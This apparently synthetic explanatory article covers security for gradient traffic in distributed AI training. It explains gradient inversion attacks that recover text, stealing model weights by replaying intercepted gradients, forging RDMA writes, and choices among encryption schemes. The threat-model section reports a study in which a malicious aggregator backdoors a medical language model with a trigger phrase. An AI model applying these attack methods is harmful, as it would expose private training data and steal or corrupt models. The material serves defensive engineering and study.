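# Protecting gradient exchange in distributed AI training: encryption, secure aggregation and zero-trust clusters

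## What machines exchange during distributed training, and over which links

Distributed training uses many processors at once to train one machine-learning model. The processors constantly exchange intermediate results, mainly gradients. Someone who can read that traffic may learn about the training data or copy the model, and someone who can alter it may damage the model. Engineers protect the exchange with link encryption, hardware that shields a computation from the machine's operator, and protocols that add up numbers without revealing the individual values. Which of these helps depends on what the machines send and who handles it on the way.

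A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input into an output. In training, the network processes a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far off its outputs are. A calculation that runs backwards through the network then produces the gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how each parameter should change to reduce the error. A rule called the optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the parameters slightly. This cycle repeats with another batch each time, tens of thousands of times or more.

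A single processor has too little memory and is too slow to train a large model. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on training traffic, that a model of 100 billion parameters at two bytes each fills about 200 GB, and that training often needs four to ten times that much memory. The simplest way to spread the work is data-parallel training. Every worker holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the batch and computes its own gradient. The workers then add up their gradients and all apply the same change, so the copies stay identical. In the tutorial's example, eight GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI training) share a batch of 524,288 tokens, or word fragments, to train a model of 128 million parameters. Each GPU ends the step with a 256 MB gradient to combine with the other seven. The gradient has one entry per parameter,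 so this traffic grows with the model.

### Adding up gradients in a ring

Workers add up their gradients with an all-reduce, in which every worker contributes a vector and receives the sum. In the crude version, each of *n* workers sends its whole gradient, of size *M*, to all the others, so each sends (*n* − 1)*M* in total. For large gradients, communication libraries usually arrange the workers in a ring instead. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three GPUs. Each cuts its gradient into three chunks, *a*, *b* and *c*, and in every exchange sends one chunk to the next worker in the ring (0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 0). Capital letters in the table are finished totals, so A = a₀ + a₁ + a₂.

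| | Worker 0 | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | a₀, b₀, c₀ | a₁, b₁, c₁ | a₂, b₂, c₂ |
| Exchange 1 sends | a₀ | b₁ | c₂ |
| Each adds its own chunk | c₀ + c₂ | a₀ + a₁ | b₁ + b₂ |
| Exchange 2 sends | c₀ + c₂ | a₀ + a₁ | b₁ + b₂ |
| Each adds its own chunk | B | C | A |
| Exchange 3 sends | B | C | A |
| Exchange 4 sends | A | B | C |
| At the end | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

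The first two exchanges build the totals (the "scatter-reduce" phase) and the last two hand them round ("all-gather"). With *n* workers there are *n* chunks of size *M*/*n*, and each phase takes *n* − 1 exchanges, so each worker sends

2(*n* − 1)/*n* × *M*.

In the ring, each of three workers sends 4/3 of the gradient's size, and each of eight GPUs with 256 MB gradients sends 448 MB. The amount each worker sends stays below twice the gradient's size however many workers join, which is why the ring suits large gradients. The number of exchanges keeps growing with the number of workers, so for small messages libraries often use a tree-shaped schedule that moves the same total in fewer rounds.

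An eavesdropper on the ring can recover worker 0's whole gradient by tapping two cables. In exchange 1, worker 0 sends a₀, an unmixed third of its own gradient, so a tap on the cable from worker 0 to worker 1 captures that third. A second tap, on the cable into worker 0, lets the eavesdropper work out the rest by subtraction. Worker 0 receives c₂ and sends c₀ + c₂, which gives c₀, and it receives b₁ + b₂ and sends B, which gives b₀. Summing gradients as they travel therefore hides very little from someone who can watch both sides of a machine. Tampering also spreads, because a false value that enters during the first two exchanges becomes part of a total that every worker receives, leaving the copies of the model identical but wrong.

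The alternative to a ring is a central aggregator, often called a parameter server. *Distributed Gradient Descent for Machine Learning*, a TU Berlin course chapter, describes a server that sends the current model to all *n* workers, averages the gradients they return, and updates the model. For a model of size *M*, the total traffic is 2*nM* per round, slightly more than the ring's 2(*n* − 1)*M*, but all of it passes through the server. With 10,000 participants, 100 million parameters and 16 bits per value, the server receives 2 TB every round. It can also read each complete gradient and identify the sender, although it needs only the sum. Secure aggregation lets the server compute that sum without seeing the individual gradients.

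### Weights and activations on the same cables

Large models do not fit on one processor, so training runs split the model as well as the data, and gradients are then only part of the traffic. In pipeline-parallel training, each worker holds a few consecutive layers, sends its activations (the intermediate values passed between layers) to the next worker, and receives gradients of those values back. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, about 50 MB crosses each boundary in each direction for every mini-batch. Tensor-parallel training splits the arithmetic inside a layer and needs far more frequent exchanges, with one all-reduce of activations every 1.5 milliseconds on the forward pass. In sharded training, such as ZeRO-3 and FSDP, each worker keeps only a slice of the parameters and fetches the other slices just before it needs them. Workers therefore exchange weights too, and total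 traffic is about 1.5 times that of plain data parallelism.

A scheme that protected only gradients could leave the model itself exposed. However, what machines send each other depends partly on how far apart they are. Engineers normally keep tensor-parallel groups inside one server, where links are fastest, and use pipeline and data parallelism between servers. Google trained Gemini Ultra that way in 2023, according to its technical report, *Gemini* (2023). It split the model within each large block of chips and used data parallelism between blocks in different data centres, so mostly gradients travelled between data centres.

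### Many local steps between exchanges

Exchanging gradients after every step requires fast links. Federated averaging, the classic method of federated learning, avoids this by letting each participant train alone for many steps before sending an update. The update is then the difference between the participant's weights at the start and end of the round.

DiLoCo ("Distributed Low-Communication"), a Google DeepMind method, adapts the idea to language models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, give the rule. Each group of machines, called a learner, takes *H* ordinary steps on its own data and then computes

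Δₘ = θ(*t* − *H*) − θₘ(*t*),

where θ(*t* − *H*) is the shared model from *H* steps ago and θₘ(*t*) is what learner *m* has made of it. The system averages the Δs and treats the average as if it were a gradient (an "outer gradient"), feeding it to a second optimiser. If that second optimiser simply subtracted the average, the result would be the mean of the learners' weights, which is federated averaging in its plain form. Adding momentum, so that earlier rounds carry over into the current one, gave better models. Exchanging once every *H* steps cuts total traffic by a factor of *H*. The outer gradients also tolerate rough rounding: at 4 bits per value the loss on held-out data rose by 0.09%, at 2 bits by 32%.

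An outer gradient has the same length as an ordinary one, so a protection that works on vectors of numbers can in principle work on either. But implementations differ in what they send over the network. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a central synchroniser running on ordinary CPUs pulls each learner's current weights and sends back updated ones, one of 24 pieces per step. An eavesdropper on that connection could collect the whole model in 24 steps, though the weights would have changed slightly between the first piece and the last. When a learner rejoins after a long failure, a healthy one sends it a full copy of the parameters and the optimiser's state.

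### The three kinds of link

Microsoft's Fairwater data centres, which Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes, contain all three kinds of link that a gradient may cross.

Inside a rack, up to 72 NVIDIA GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's proprietary GPU-to-GPU connection, at 1.8 terabytes per second. Within a server, the general-purpose PCIe connection also links processors, GPUs and network cards. Lee and colleagues count both connections as untrusted because they run outside the chip packages, where someone with physical access could probe them. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's counterpart to NVLink, which joins up to 9,216 of its TPU chips, with electrical cables inside a rack and fibre and optical switches between racks. A single machine's internal connections can therefore span a large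 part of a data hall, and chips write directly into one another's memory across them.

Servers are usually connected by InfiniBand, a dedicated high-performance network, or by Ethernet. Both carry RDMA, which lets one machine's network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. Microsoft uses Ethernet at 800 gigabits per second, with its own operating system on the switches. RDMA over Ethernet commonly travels in standard internet packets. Avesani and colleagues point out that ordinary packet-inspection tools can often capture and analyse this traffic, whereas NVLink traffic is hard to observe without special hardware. They present this as useful to researchers, but it is equally useful to an intruder who controls a switch.

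Gradients travel between sites over long-distance fibre. Microsoft built a dedicated optical network for AI traffic and reports laying over 120,000 miles of new fibre across the United States in a year.

Ownership of these links varies more than their technology. A company that trains in its own buildings, as Google and Microsoft do, controls the first two kinds of link and sometimes the third. A company that rents GPUs owns none of them. The cloud provider runs the servers and switches, and the long-distance fibre belongs either to the provider or to a telecommunications carrier that leases capacity to the provider. When several organisations train together, each controls only its own end of the path.

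### Published accounts of training across sites

Google has documented this practice in the most detail. Its report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous data-parallel training (all workers in step) across multiple pods of 8,960 TPUs each, in multiple data centres. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, a figure that Jouppi and colleagues (2026) repeat in rounded form. Some chips silently produced wrong numbers. The Gemini team replayed about 0.25% of steps because it suspected corruption, and 6% of those replays revealed real hardware corruption. Altered values can therefore come from routine faults as well as attacks. The team looked for them through suspicious metrics and per-device checksums, but these checks target failing chips, not an adversary who keeps the metrics looking normal.

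Microsoft makes a broader claim with less evidence. It has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". But Microsoft also presents the network as a way to allocate many different workloads among sites, and its technical post gives no measurements from a single run that spans them. The post covers cooling, cable lengths and congestion in detail but doesn't mention encryption.

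The third account concerns much slower links. In April 2026 Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a speed he considers achievable with existing connections between facilities. He says the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation, but in the accompanying paper Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a serious conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth in advance. The more robust finding is that the eight learners ran about as fast spread across the country as in one data centre. If training can run over modest links, its owner no longer needs a private network, and more of the traffic may travel over connections that somebody else operates.

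### Authenticated encryption, and two cases

The basic defence for any of these links is authenticated encryption, which hides a message and reveals any alteration of it. The usual form is AES-GCM, in which sender and receiver share a secret key. For each message, the sender takes a number it has never used with that key (a nonce), appends a counter, and encrypts the result with the AES cipher for each successive counter value. This produces a stream of random-looking bits, which the sender combines with the message bit by bit. The receiver generates the same stream and removes it. This "counter mode" alone hides a gradient but does not prevent tampering, because flipping a bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the message. An attacker who guessed where a value sat could reverse its sign without knowing the key. GCM therefore adds a tag, a short checksum over the encrypted text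 that only a holder of the key can compute, and the receiver discards any message whose tag does not match. Reusing a nonce with the same key badly weakens both secrecy and tamper detection.

Encryption with AES-GCM protects gradients only in transit. The ciphertexts cannot be meaningfully added, so each worker in a ring all-reduce has to decrypt the chunk it receives, add its own and encrypt the result before sending it. Any machine that does the adding therefore has access to the unencrypted values. In tests by Lee and colleagues, decrypting and re-encrypting at each step slowed training several-fold on four GPUs.

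Whether that matters depends on whose machines they are. In the single-owner case, one company trains its own model on infrastructure it does not fully trust, such as a rented cluster or a leased line between two regions. All the workers run for that company, so they can share keys. The adversary may be the cloud operator, the carrier, another tenant or an intruder, and the company has to keep plaintext away from them, both on the cables and inside the machines.

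In the multi-party case, several participants train a model together without sharing their raw data, as when hospitals build a diagnostic model but may not show each other their patients' data. The aggregator and the other participants are possible adversaries as well as the intended recipients of the traffic. Encrypting the links protects the updates from outsiders but not from the aggregator, which holds the keys and can read each hospital's update as it arrives. A participant can also send a harmful update that is correctly encrypted and has a valid authentication tag. If the hospitals rent their computers from a cloud provider, they also have the single owner's problem.

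## What an attacker can learn from gradients, and how to set the threat model

Participants in federated learning keep their raw data local, but this protects the data only if nobody can reconstruct the training examples from a gradient. When the gradient comes from one example and the simplest kind of layer, an attacker can reconstruct that example with a single division.

### One example, one linear layer

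A linear layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W* and adds a list of constants *b*, the bias, to give the output *y* = *Wx* + *b*. Let δᵢ stand for how fast the loss changes with the output *y*ᵢ. A small increase in the weight *W*ᵢⱼ changes *y*ᵢ by *x*ⱼ times that increase, and a small increase in *b*ᵢ changes *y*ᵢ by the same amount. The gradient's entries are therefore

∂*L*/∂*W*ᵢⱼ = δᵢ*x*ⱼ and ∂*L*/∂*b*ᵢ = δᵢ.

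Dividing the first by the second leaves *x*ⱼ, for any output where δᵢ is not zero.

For example, if a layer with two outputs has the input (2, −1, 3) and δ = (0.5, −0.2), its weight gradient has the rows (1.0, −0.5, 1.5) and (−0.4, 0.2, −0.6), and its bias gradient is (0.5, −0.2). Dividing either row by its bias entry recovers the input, (2, −1, 3). In the first layer of an image classifier, those numbers are pixels. In a language model, they are an embedding, the list of numbers that represents one token, and the attacker can find the token by looking up the embedding in the model's table.

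With a second example in the batch, division no longer recovers an input, because the two gradients are added together. Suppose the second input is (0, 4, 1) with δ = (0.5, 0.6). The summed rows are (1.0, 1.5, 2.0) and (−0.4, 2.6, 0), and the summed bias gradient is (1.0, 0.4). Dividing gives (1, 1.5, 2) and (−1, 6.5, 0), neither of which is an input. But each row is still a weighted sum of the two inputs, so it lies in the plane that they span, and an attacker can check a guess by testing whether it lies in that plane. The true input (2, −1, 3) does, since it is 1.5 times the first summed row minus 1.25 times the second, while a wrong guess such as (1, 0, 0) does not.

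### From matching gradients to reading text

In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han introduced a more general attack, which treats inversion as a search. The attacker starts with random data *x*, computes the gradient it would produce, and measures the distance to the observed gradient *g*. The attacker then adjusts *x* to shrink that distance and repeats:

find *x* that minimises distance(∇*L*(*x*), *g*).

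This worked well on images, where a slightly wrong pixel does little harm. Text is harder because a slightly wrong embedding may not match any word, and the right words in the wrong order can produce almost the same gradient as the original text. *LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) alternated between adjusting embeddings and reordering tokens, keeping a new order if it fitted the gradient and if GPT-2, a small language model, gave it a high probability. It was the first attack to recover text from batches of more than one example. The attack requires the correct label, which is a mild assumption because most of the tasks tested had only two possible labels.

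*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses the plane test instead of the search. Every token's embedding passes through a linear layer at the start of the model's attention mechanism, so that layer's gradient is built from the embeddings. As long as the batch has fewer tokens than the model's hidden dimension (the length of an embedding), a wrong token almost never passes the test by chance. The attack tests every token in the vocabulary at every position, then assembles sentences one token at a time by repeating the test on the second layer. Petrov and colleagues report nearly exact recovery of whole batches of up to 128 sequences, in tests that included GPT-2, LLaMa-2 and BERT.

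### Large batches, long texts and many local steps

Li and Li (2026) compared these attacks with their own, SOMP, on GPT-J-6B. SOMP generates candidate sentences and picks the few whose gradients best add up to the observed gradient. The training data were film reviews cut off at 512 tokens. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words the reconstruction shares with the original, regardless of order.

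| Attack | Batch of 1 | Batch of 2 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 31.9 | 12.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| DAGER | 99.2 | 93.2 | 88.5 | 69.3 |
| SOMP | 99.5 | 98.3 | 94.4 | 88.4 |

ROUGE-1 somewhat overstates an attack's success, because film reviews share many words. With 16 reviews, SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER 31.6 on a stricter metric, which Li and Li label ROUGE-L in one table and ROUGE-2 in another. Both scores come from Li and Li, who designed SOMP and reimplemented the rival attacks themselves.

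Length alone gives little protection, since DAGER scored 99.2 on a single long review. The total number of tokens mixed into one gradient is what limits the attack. GPT-J's hidden dimension is 4,096, which eight reviews of 512 tokens would reach exactly. Near that total, the attacker can no longer use the gradient to rule out wrong tokens.

Rounding and light noise defeat DAGER but not every attack. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces DAGER's pass-or-fail test with a gradual one that moves each guessed embedding towards the region the gradient allows. On Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT, with sequences of only 16 tokens, TIGER scored 98.8 on ROUGE-1 for a single sequence and 92.2 for a batch of eight. With gradients stored in a common 16-bit format, TIGER still scored 94.5 on a batch of four, while DAGER fell to zero.

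They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every gradient entry, and TIGER's score dropped to 71.1 for one sequence and 19.4 for eight. In a separate fine-tuning test, this noise had little effect on the model's accuracy, which held up until the standard deviation passed about 0.01. They did not run the attack at that higher level, so a defender may be able to weaken it further without losing much accuracy. This kind of noise gives no formal privacy guarantee, because differential privacy also requires a limit on each example's influence.

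Many local steps gave little protection in Li and Li's experiment, where a participant trained GPT-2 on short film reviews for several passes before sending an update. SOMP scored 99.1 after two passes and 95.7 after twenty. This is likely because fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the total change still resembles one gradient multiplied by a constant. But these passes reused the same data. In DiLoCo, each local step normally uses fresh text, so an update mixes far more tokens and should be harder to invert.

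Pre-training a language model from scratch combines far more tokens in each gradient than these experiments did. In the eight-GPU example of the previous section, each worker's gradient covers 65,536 tokens. The smallest GPT-2, a model of similar size, has a hidden dimension of 768, so that gradient covers about 85 times as many tokens as DAGER's test can handle. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) recovered exact sentences from combined updates when the number of tokens was up to four times the hidden dimension. The evidence that an attacker can recover training text is therefore strong for fine-tuning on small batches, as a group of hospitals might do, and weak for large pre-training runs.

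### Why partial protection fails

An attacker doesn't need the whole gradient. DAGER uses only the gradients of the first two attention layers, so one intercepted chunk of a ring all-reduce may be enough if it contains them. Fine-tuning only a small part of the model doesn't prevent this leakage. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gradients of these matrices still reveal tokens.

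Encrypting only the most revealing part has the same weakness. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested this on an image classifier in *Combating Deep Leakage from Gradients in Cross-Silo Federated Learning with QKD*. Their attackers knew the correct label and had an image generator trained on similar pictures. Even after the researchers deleted all gradients from the layer thought to hold the most information, the attacks produced a recognisable crab on a rock. Encrypting the sign of every gradient entry worked better, but one attack still produced a crab-like animal. The researchers show only one picture and say others gave similar results. AES-GCM can encrypt the whole message, so there is rarely a good reason to take the risk.

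Pipeline-parallel training also exposes activations, which may be easier to read than gradients. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a method for recovering text from intercepted activations, given the model's weights and tokeniser. Each token's activations are sent as a separate list of numbers, so a large batch does not mix tokens together as it does in a gradient.

Nearly all these attacks require the attacker to have the model. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) states the usual assumption that the adversary intercepts a participant's traffic and knows the full architecture and parameters. TIGER also requires the batch size and the length of each sequence. In federated learning, the aggregator and every participant have the weights by design. An outsider has to get them some other way, possibly from the traffic.

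### Losing the weights

A company that trains alone on public web text may not care much if an attacker recovers a few sentences of it, but it will care about losing the model, which may have been very expensive to train.

In plain gradient descent, every worker applies the same rule,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η*G*ₜ,

where θₜ is the weights at step *t*, *G*ₜ the combined gradient and η the learning rate, a number that sets the size of each change. Shrikanth and colleagues run the rule backwards: a participant who receives the weights before and after a round subtracts them to get the combined gradient. An eavesdropper can run it forwards. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, the learning rate is 0.1, and the next two combined gradients are 0.2 and −0.3. The weight becomes 0.48 and then 0.51, and the eavesdropper's copy matches the workers' at each step. Doing this for every parameter and every step yields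 the finished model, without any training data and without computing a single gradient.

The eavesdropper would need to know or capture:

- **The starting weights.** If the company is fine-tuning a public model, anyone can download them. If it starts from random weights, the eavesdropper has to catch them when the software copies them to the workers at the start, or steal a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights).
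- **Every combined gradient.** In the three-worker ring, the cable from worker 0 to worker 1 carries the finished totals A and B, and the next cable carries C, so two taps are enough.
- **The update rule.** Large runs mostly use optimisers such as Adam, which scale each change by running averages of past gradients. An eavesdropper who listens from the first step can keep the same averages. One who joins later also needs a copy of the optimiser's state. In both cases the learning-rate schedule matters, as does any clipping (scaling down unusually large gradients).
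- **The layout.** The eavesdropper has to know which bytes belong to which parameter, which depends on the architecture and the training software.

An attacker can tolerate missing one step. Under plain gradient descent, this leaves an error equal to the missed change, and the error doesn't grow, because later changes come from the workers' real gradients. With Adam, the missed gradient also disturbs the running averages, but this effect fades.

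This follows from the arithmetic of training, but the inversion papers above do not test it. For the 200 GB model of the previous section, an eavesdropper would also need 2 petabytes to store the combined gradients of 10,000 steps. The eavesdropper could instead apply each gradient and then discard it, but would need machines fast enough to keep up with the run.

Sharded training makes the theft much easier because the workers send one another the weights. An eavesdropper who can see all the traffic needs only one complete step, about 200 GB in the same example, and doesn't need a starting checkpoint or the optimiser settings. If they capture the last step, they get the finished model. A company would therefore still expose that model if it encrypted its links only for the early part of a run, or only for gradients.

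Designs that aim to protect data can leave the model's weights exposed. Wang and colleagues encrypt the gradients that data centres send to their server but see no need to encrypt the updated weights on the way back. They reason that an attacker who extracted a training example from those weights could not tell which data centre it came from. That may suit their purpose, but a company protecting its model would expose its main asset by sending the weights unencrypted. An eavesdropper would also obtain the current weights that gradient inversion requires.

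### Setting the threat model

A threat model lists the adversaries a design must withstand and what each can do. The table at the end of this section works as a checklist. For each row, the engineer names the people or companies who hold the position it describes or could take it over, and crosses out the row only if there are none. The remaining rows show which protections the design needs.

A single owner training on a rented cluster normally keeps only the rows for the network eavesdropper, the cloud operator and the stolen administrator account. The aggregator is then one of the owner's machines, and the same protections cover it. Hospitals that train together on rented machines keep all six rows. An attacker can also hold more than one position. For example, a participant already has the current weights, so tapping another participant's unencrypted link gives it most of what gradient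 inversion requires.

A curious aggregator does its job correctly but studies what it receives, while a malicious one also interferes, for example by changing the model it sends out so that the returning gradients reveal more. Zhu and colleagues demonstrate a less visible kind of interference. Their server runs every round as agreed, reconstructs some of the participants' text from their gradients, and uses it to fine-tune the final model just before release. The released model answers medical questions normally, but recommends a chosen clinic when a question contains a trigger phrase. The trigger worked nearly every time, and the server had to reconstruct text from only 5 to 20% of the gradients.

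The stolen text made the change hard to notice. In a preliminary comparison using LLaMA-3.1-8B and four participants, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on invented questions and answers instead of the stolen text. The trigger still worked 93% of the time, but the quality of ordinary answers fell from 7.69 to 4.67 out of 10. With the participants' own data, it fell only to 7.47. Secure aggregation would hide the individual gradients the server used here, but the server would still control the model it releases.

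Lee and colleagues model the cloud operator with the assumptions behind NVIDIA's confidential computing, in which the adversary controls all the software on the host machine and has physical access to the connections between chips. They leave out side channels, which leak information through things like timing or power use, so an engineer who worries about those has to list them separately.

An attacker with a stolen administrator account can bypass most of the cryptography in the table, because the system decrypts data for anyone logged in as an authorised user. The damage depends on the account's permissions.

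| Adversary | What it can read | What it can alter | Protection that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | Everything on unencrypted links: gradients, activations and, in sharded training, weights | Nothing with a passive tap; any unauthenticated message if it controls a switch or router | Authenticated encryption on every link, though traffic volume and timing stay visible |
| Cloud operator | Memory, storage and internal connections of the machines it runs, so weights and training data as well as gradients | Software, stored data and messages; it can also stop the run | Confidential computing, with attestation before any machine receives keys or data |
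| Curious aggregator | Each participant's update, who sent it, and the current model | Nothing, since it follows the protocol | Secure aggregation or homomorphic encryption, so that it handles only sums or ciphertexts |
| Malicious aggregator | The same, and possibly more if it changes the model to make updates more revealing | The shared model, the training settings and the final release | Secure aggregation designed for a malicious server, plus attestation of the aggregator's software and tests of the released model |
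| Dishonest participant | The shared model and, by subtraction, the combined update, from which it may recover other participants' text | Its own update, which it can poison | Limits on the size of each update, checks for outliers, and differential privacy; link encryption does not help |
| Stolen administrator account | Whatever the account can open: checkpoints, training data, logs, perhaps keys | Code, settings, checkpoints and access rights | Zero-trust access control: short-lived credentials, narrow permissions, a second person's approval for sensitive actions, and logs that the account cannot edit |

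## Encrypting the network within and between data centres

Authenticated encryption on every link would stop a network eavesdropper from reading gradients, but they often cross a training cluster as plaintext because encryption usually runs in software that training traffic bypasses. When a browser or a database sends data, the packets pass through the operating system, and either it or the application encrypts them on the way. RDMA is fast because it avoids that route. The network card reads the gradient directly from memory, often the GPU's own, and sends it. Inavolu and Hasan (2026) point out in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* that RDMA traffic therefore bypasses both TLS, which protects web pages, and the Linux kernel's version of IPsec, which protects packets between pairs of machines.

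RoCEv2, the form of RDMA that runs over Ethernet in standard internet packets, has no built-in encryption. Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) note in *RoCE BALBOA* that RDMA originated in high-performance computing, a very different setting from a shared cloud. An application could encrypt its data before handing it to the network card, but Taranov (2021) objects in *sRDMA* that the host's processor would then have to encrypt and decrypt everything, which gives up much of the advantage of RDMA. An attacker could still resend an old message, and the receiving card would write it to memory unchecked.

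### What NCCL encrypts

Most GPU training jobs exchange gradients through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for all-reduce and similar operations. NVIDIA states in its documentation that NCCL does not encrypt network traffic by default and that users are responsible for running it on a secure network. Engineers can build NCCL with TLS 1.3, using a secret of at least 32 bytes that every process in the job holds from the start. TLS then protects only what NCCL sends over its own TCP sockets, which includes start-up and coordination messages, and gradients if the job uses the socket transport. It does not cover NVLink or RDMA, so a job on a RoCEv2 cluster can send all its gradients in plaintext even with encryption switched on.

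The owner could force NCCL to use sockets for everything, but that would slow transfers. In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026) measured 37.2 gigabits per second for RDMA between two servers with 40-gigabit cards, but 21.6 for TCP. Latency was 0.74 microseconds for RDMA and 8.95 for TCP. The TCP figures don't include encryption.

### Forging an RDMA write

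Without encryption, RDMA relies on numbers inside each packet to block unauthorised access. A packet that writes to another machine's memory must carry a 32-bit key for that memory, the right connection number and a plausible sequence number. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that these checks fail against attackers in the network and on the hosts. In the accompanying code, Taranov and Rothenberger list ten weaknesses, including poorly randomised memory keys, connection numbers that count upwards, and a fixed starting sequence number. An attacker who taps the network doesn't have to guess the access token, because each message includes it, as Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues explain.

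In a training cluster, an attacker could use a forged write to change a gradient buffer just before a worker adds it to the total, and every worker would then receive the false sum. Xing and Hsu cite earlier findings that RDMA systems cannot produce audit trails for forensics, so the target's logs may have no record of the write. The attack might first appear as an unexplained jump in the loss, or it might cause no noticeable symptoms.

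Authenticated encryption blocks forgeries from the network but protects less against an intruder on one of the hosts. If the network card encrypts whatever its host sends, a packet forged on that host will carry a valid authentication tag.

### Five places to put the encryption

MACsec is the Ethernet standard for encrypting a single link. *Ultra-Low Latency (ULL) Networks* (2018), a survey of networking standards, describes its key-agreement protocol and its use of AES-GCM. MACsec encrypts whole Ethernet frames, so it protects RoCEv2 and all other traffic on the link. When it runs hop by hop, though, each switch decrypts the frame and encrypts it again for the next link, so an intruder who controls a switch can read the traffic even though someone tapping a fibre cannot.

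IPsec can run between the two hosts, so the switches only forward ciphertext and cannot add up gradients as they pass. The network card has to store more data, because every connection needs its own key and counter. Taranov puts this at 32 bytes per connection with 128-bit keys, or 3.2 MB for 100,000 connections. He also objects that IPsec sets its rules by remote address and cannot tell one RDMA connection from another, though he was presenting a rival design.

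Google's PSP reduces the memory needed on the receiving card, which works out each connection's key from a master key and a number in the packet header instead of looking it up in a table. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes PSP as one of the influences on Ultra Ethernet, an open standard for AI and high-performance networks. Ultra Ethernet's optional security layer gives a group of cards, called a secure domain, one shared key. A central manager hands out the key and replaces it when membership changes.

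| Scheme and what it protects | Where the keys live | What the network card must hold | Who can still read the traffic | Hardware and RDMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec: each link | In the ports at both ends of the link | One set of keys per link | Every switch that decrypts and re-encrypts | Common in switches and routers, and in some network cards; covers RoCEv2 but not InfiniBand |
| IPsec: each pair of hosts | On the hosts or their cards | A key and counter for each connection | The two hosts | Some RDMA cards since 2020; covers RoCEv2 but not InfiniBand |
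| TLS: each connection | In the application's memory | Nothing, unless the card does the encryption | The two applications and whoever controls their machines | Runs on any processor; does not cover RDMA |
| PSP: each connection | A master key in the receiving card; a derived key at the sender | Little on receipt beyond the master key | The two hosts | Google's network and some NVIDIA cards; covers RDMA only where the card applies PSP itself |
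| Ultra Ethernet security: each group of cards | With every member and the central manager | One group key, plus packet counters | Every member of the group | Optional in a standard published in 2025; covers Ultra Ethernet's own RDMA |

A shared group key suits a single owner whose workers all belong to one job. It is a poor choice for hospitals that don't trust one another, because any member with the key can decrypt the others' packets. Even for a single owner, an intruder who extracts the key from one machine can read the whole group's traffic until the manager replaces the key.

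Ultra Ethernet treats switches as untrusted but still needs them to report congestion. The congestion marks are not authenticated, because switches must be able to change them. A hostile switch could therefore slow a training run by marking packets falsely, though it could not read or alter the gradients.

### Packet overhead and key lifetime

Ultra Ethernet's security layer adds a 12-byte header and a 16-byte tag to each packet, 28 bytes in all, or 32 if the packet also names its source explicitly. The other headers in a typical packet take up 84 bytes: 20 for IP, 8 for UDP, 12 for delivery and 44 for the memory operation. The space left for gradients is

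1,500 − 84 = 1,416 bytes without encryption, and 1,416 − 28 = 1,388 with it;

4,096 − 84 = 4,012 bytes without encryption, and 4,012 − 28 = 3,984 with it.

Encryption therefore takes up 2.0% of the useful space in a 1,500-byte packet and 0.7% in a 4,096-byte packet. In the earlier eight-GPU example, where each GPU sends 448 MB per step, this adds about 10 MB of traffic with the smaller packets or 3 MB with the larger ones.

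Replacing keys is harder than finding room for the tags. AES-GCM becomes less safe as one key encrypts more packets, and Hoefler and colleagues put the limit for one key at between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets, depending on the security assumptions. A card that fills an 800-gigabit link with 4,096-byte packets sends about 24 million a second, so it would reach the lower limit in 5.5 seconds and the upper one in 17 minutes. A thousand such cards encrypting directly with the group key would reach the upper limit in about a second.

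To get round this, the standard lets each card derive its own key from the group key, and derive new ones automatically as its packet counter rises. Receivers also hold several numbered group keys at once, and the sender puts the key's number in each packet, so the manager can introduce a new key while packets that use the old one are still arriving.

### Measured costs of AES on RDMA traffic

Two recent experiments put AES at different points on the path.

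| Where AES ran | Hardware | Link speed | Throughput with AES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network card | AMD Alveo U55C, a card with a reprogrammable chip | 100 Gb/s | Full link speed |
| Host processor | 16-core AMD EPYC 7302P with a ConnectX-5 card | 100 Gb/s | About 29 Gb/s on gigabyte-sized transfers |
| Switch | Intel Tofino, with ConnectX-3 cards in the servers | 40 Gb/s | 1.9 Gb/s with 128-byte payloads |

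The first two rows come from Heer and colleagues. Encryption on their card added ten clock cycles. They report this as 25 nanoseconds, but at the design's stated 250 MHz clock it would be 40. Either delay is negligible compared with a network round trip. The processor's result looks somewhat worse than it should, because part of the gap came from how the test notified the processor that data had arrived.

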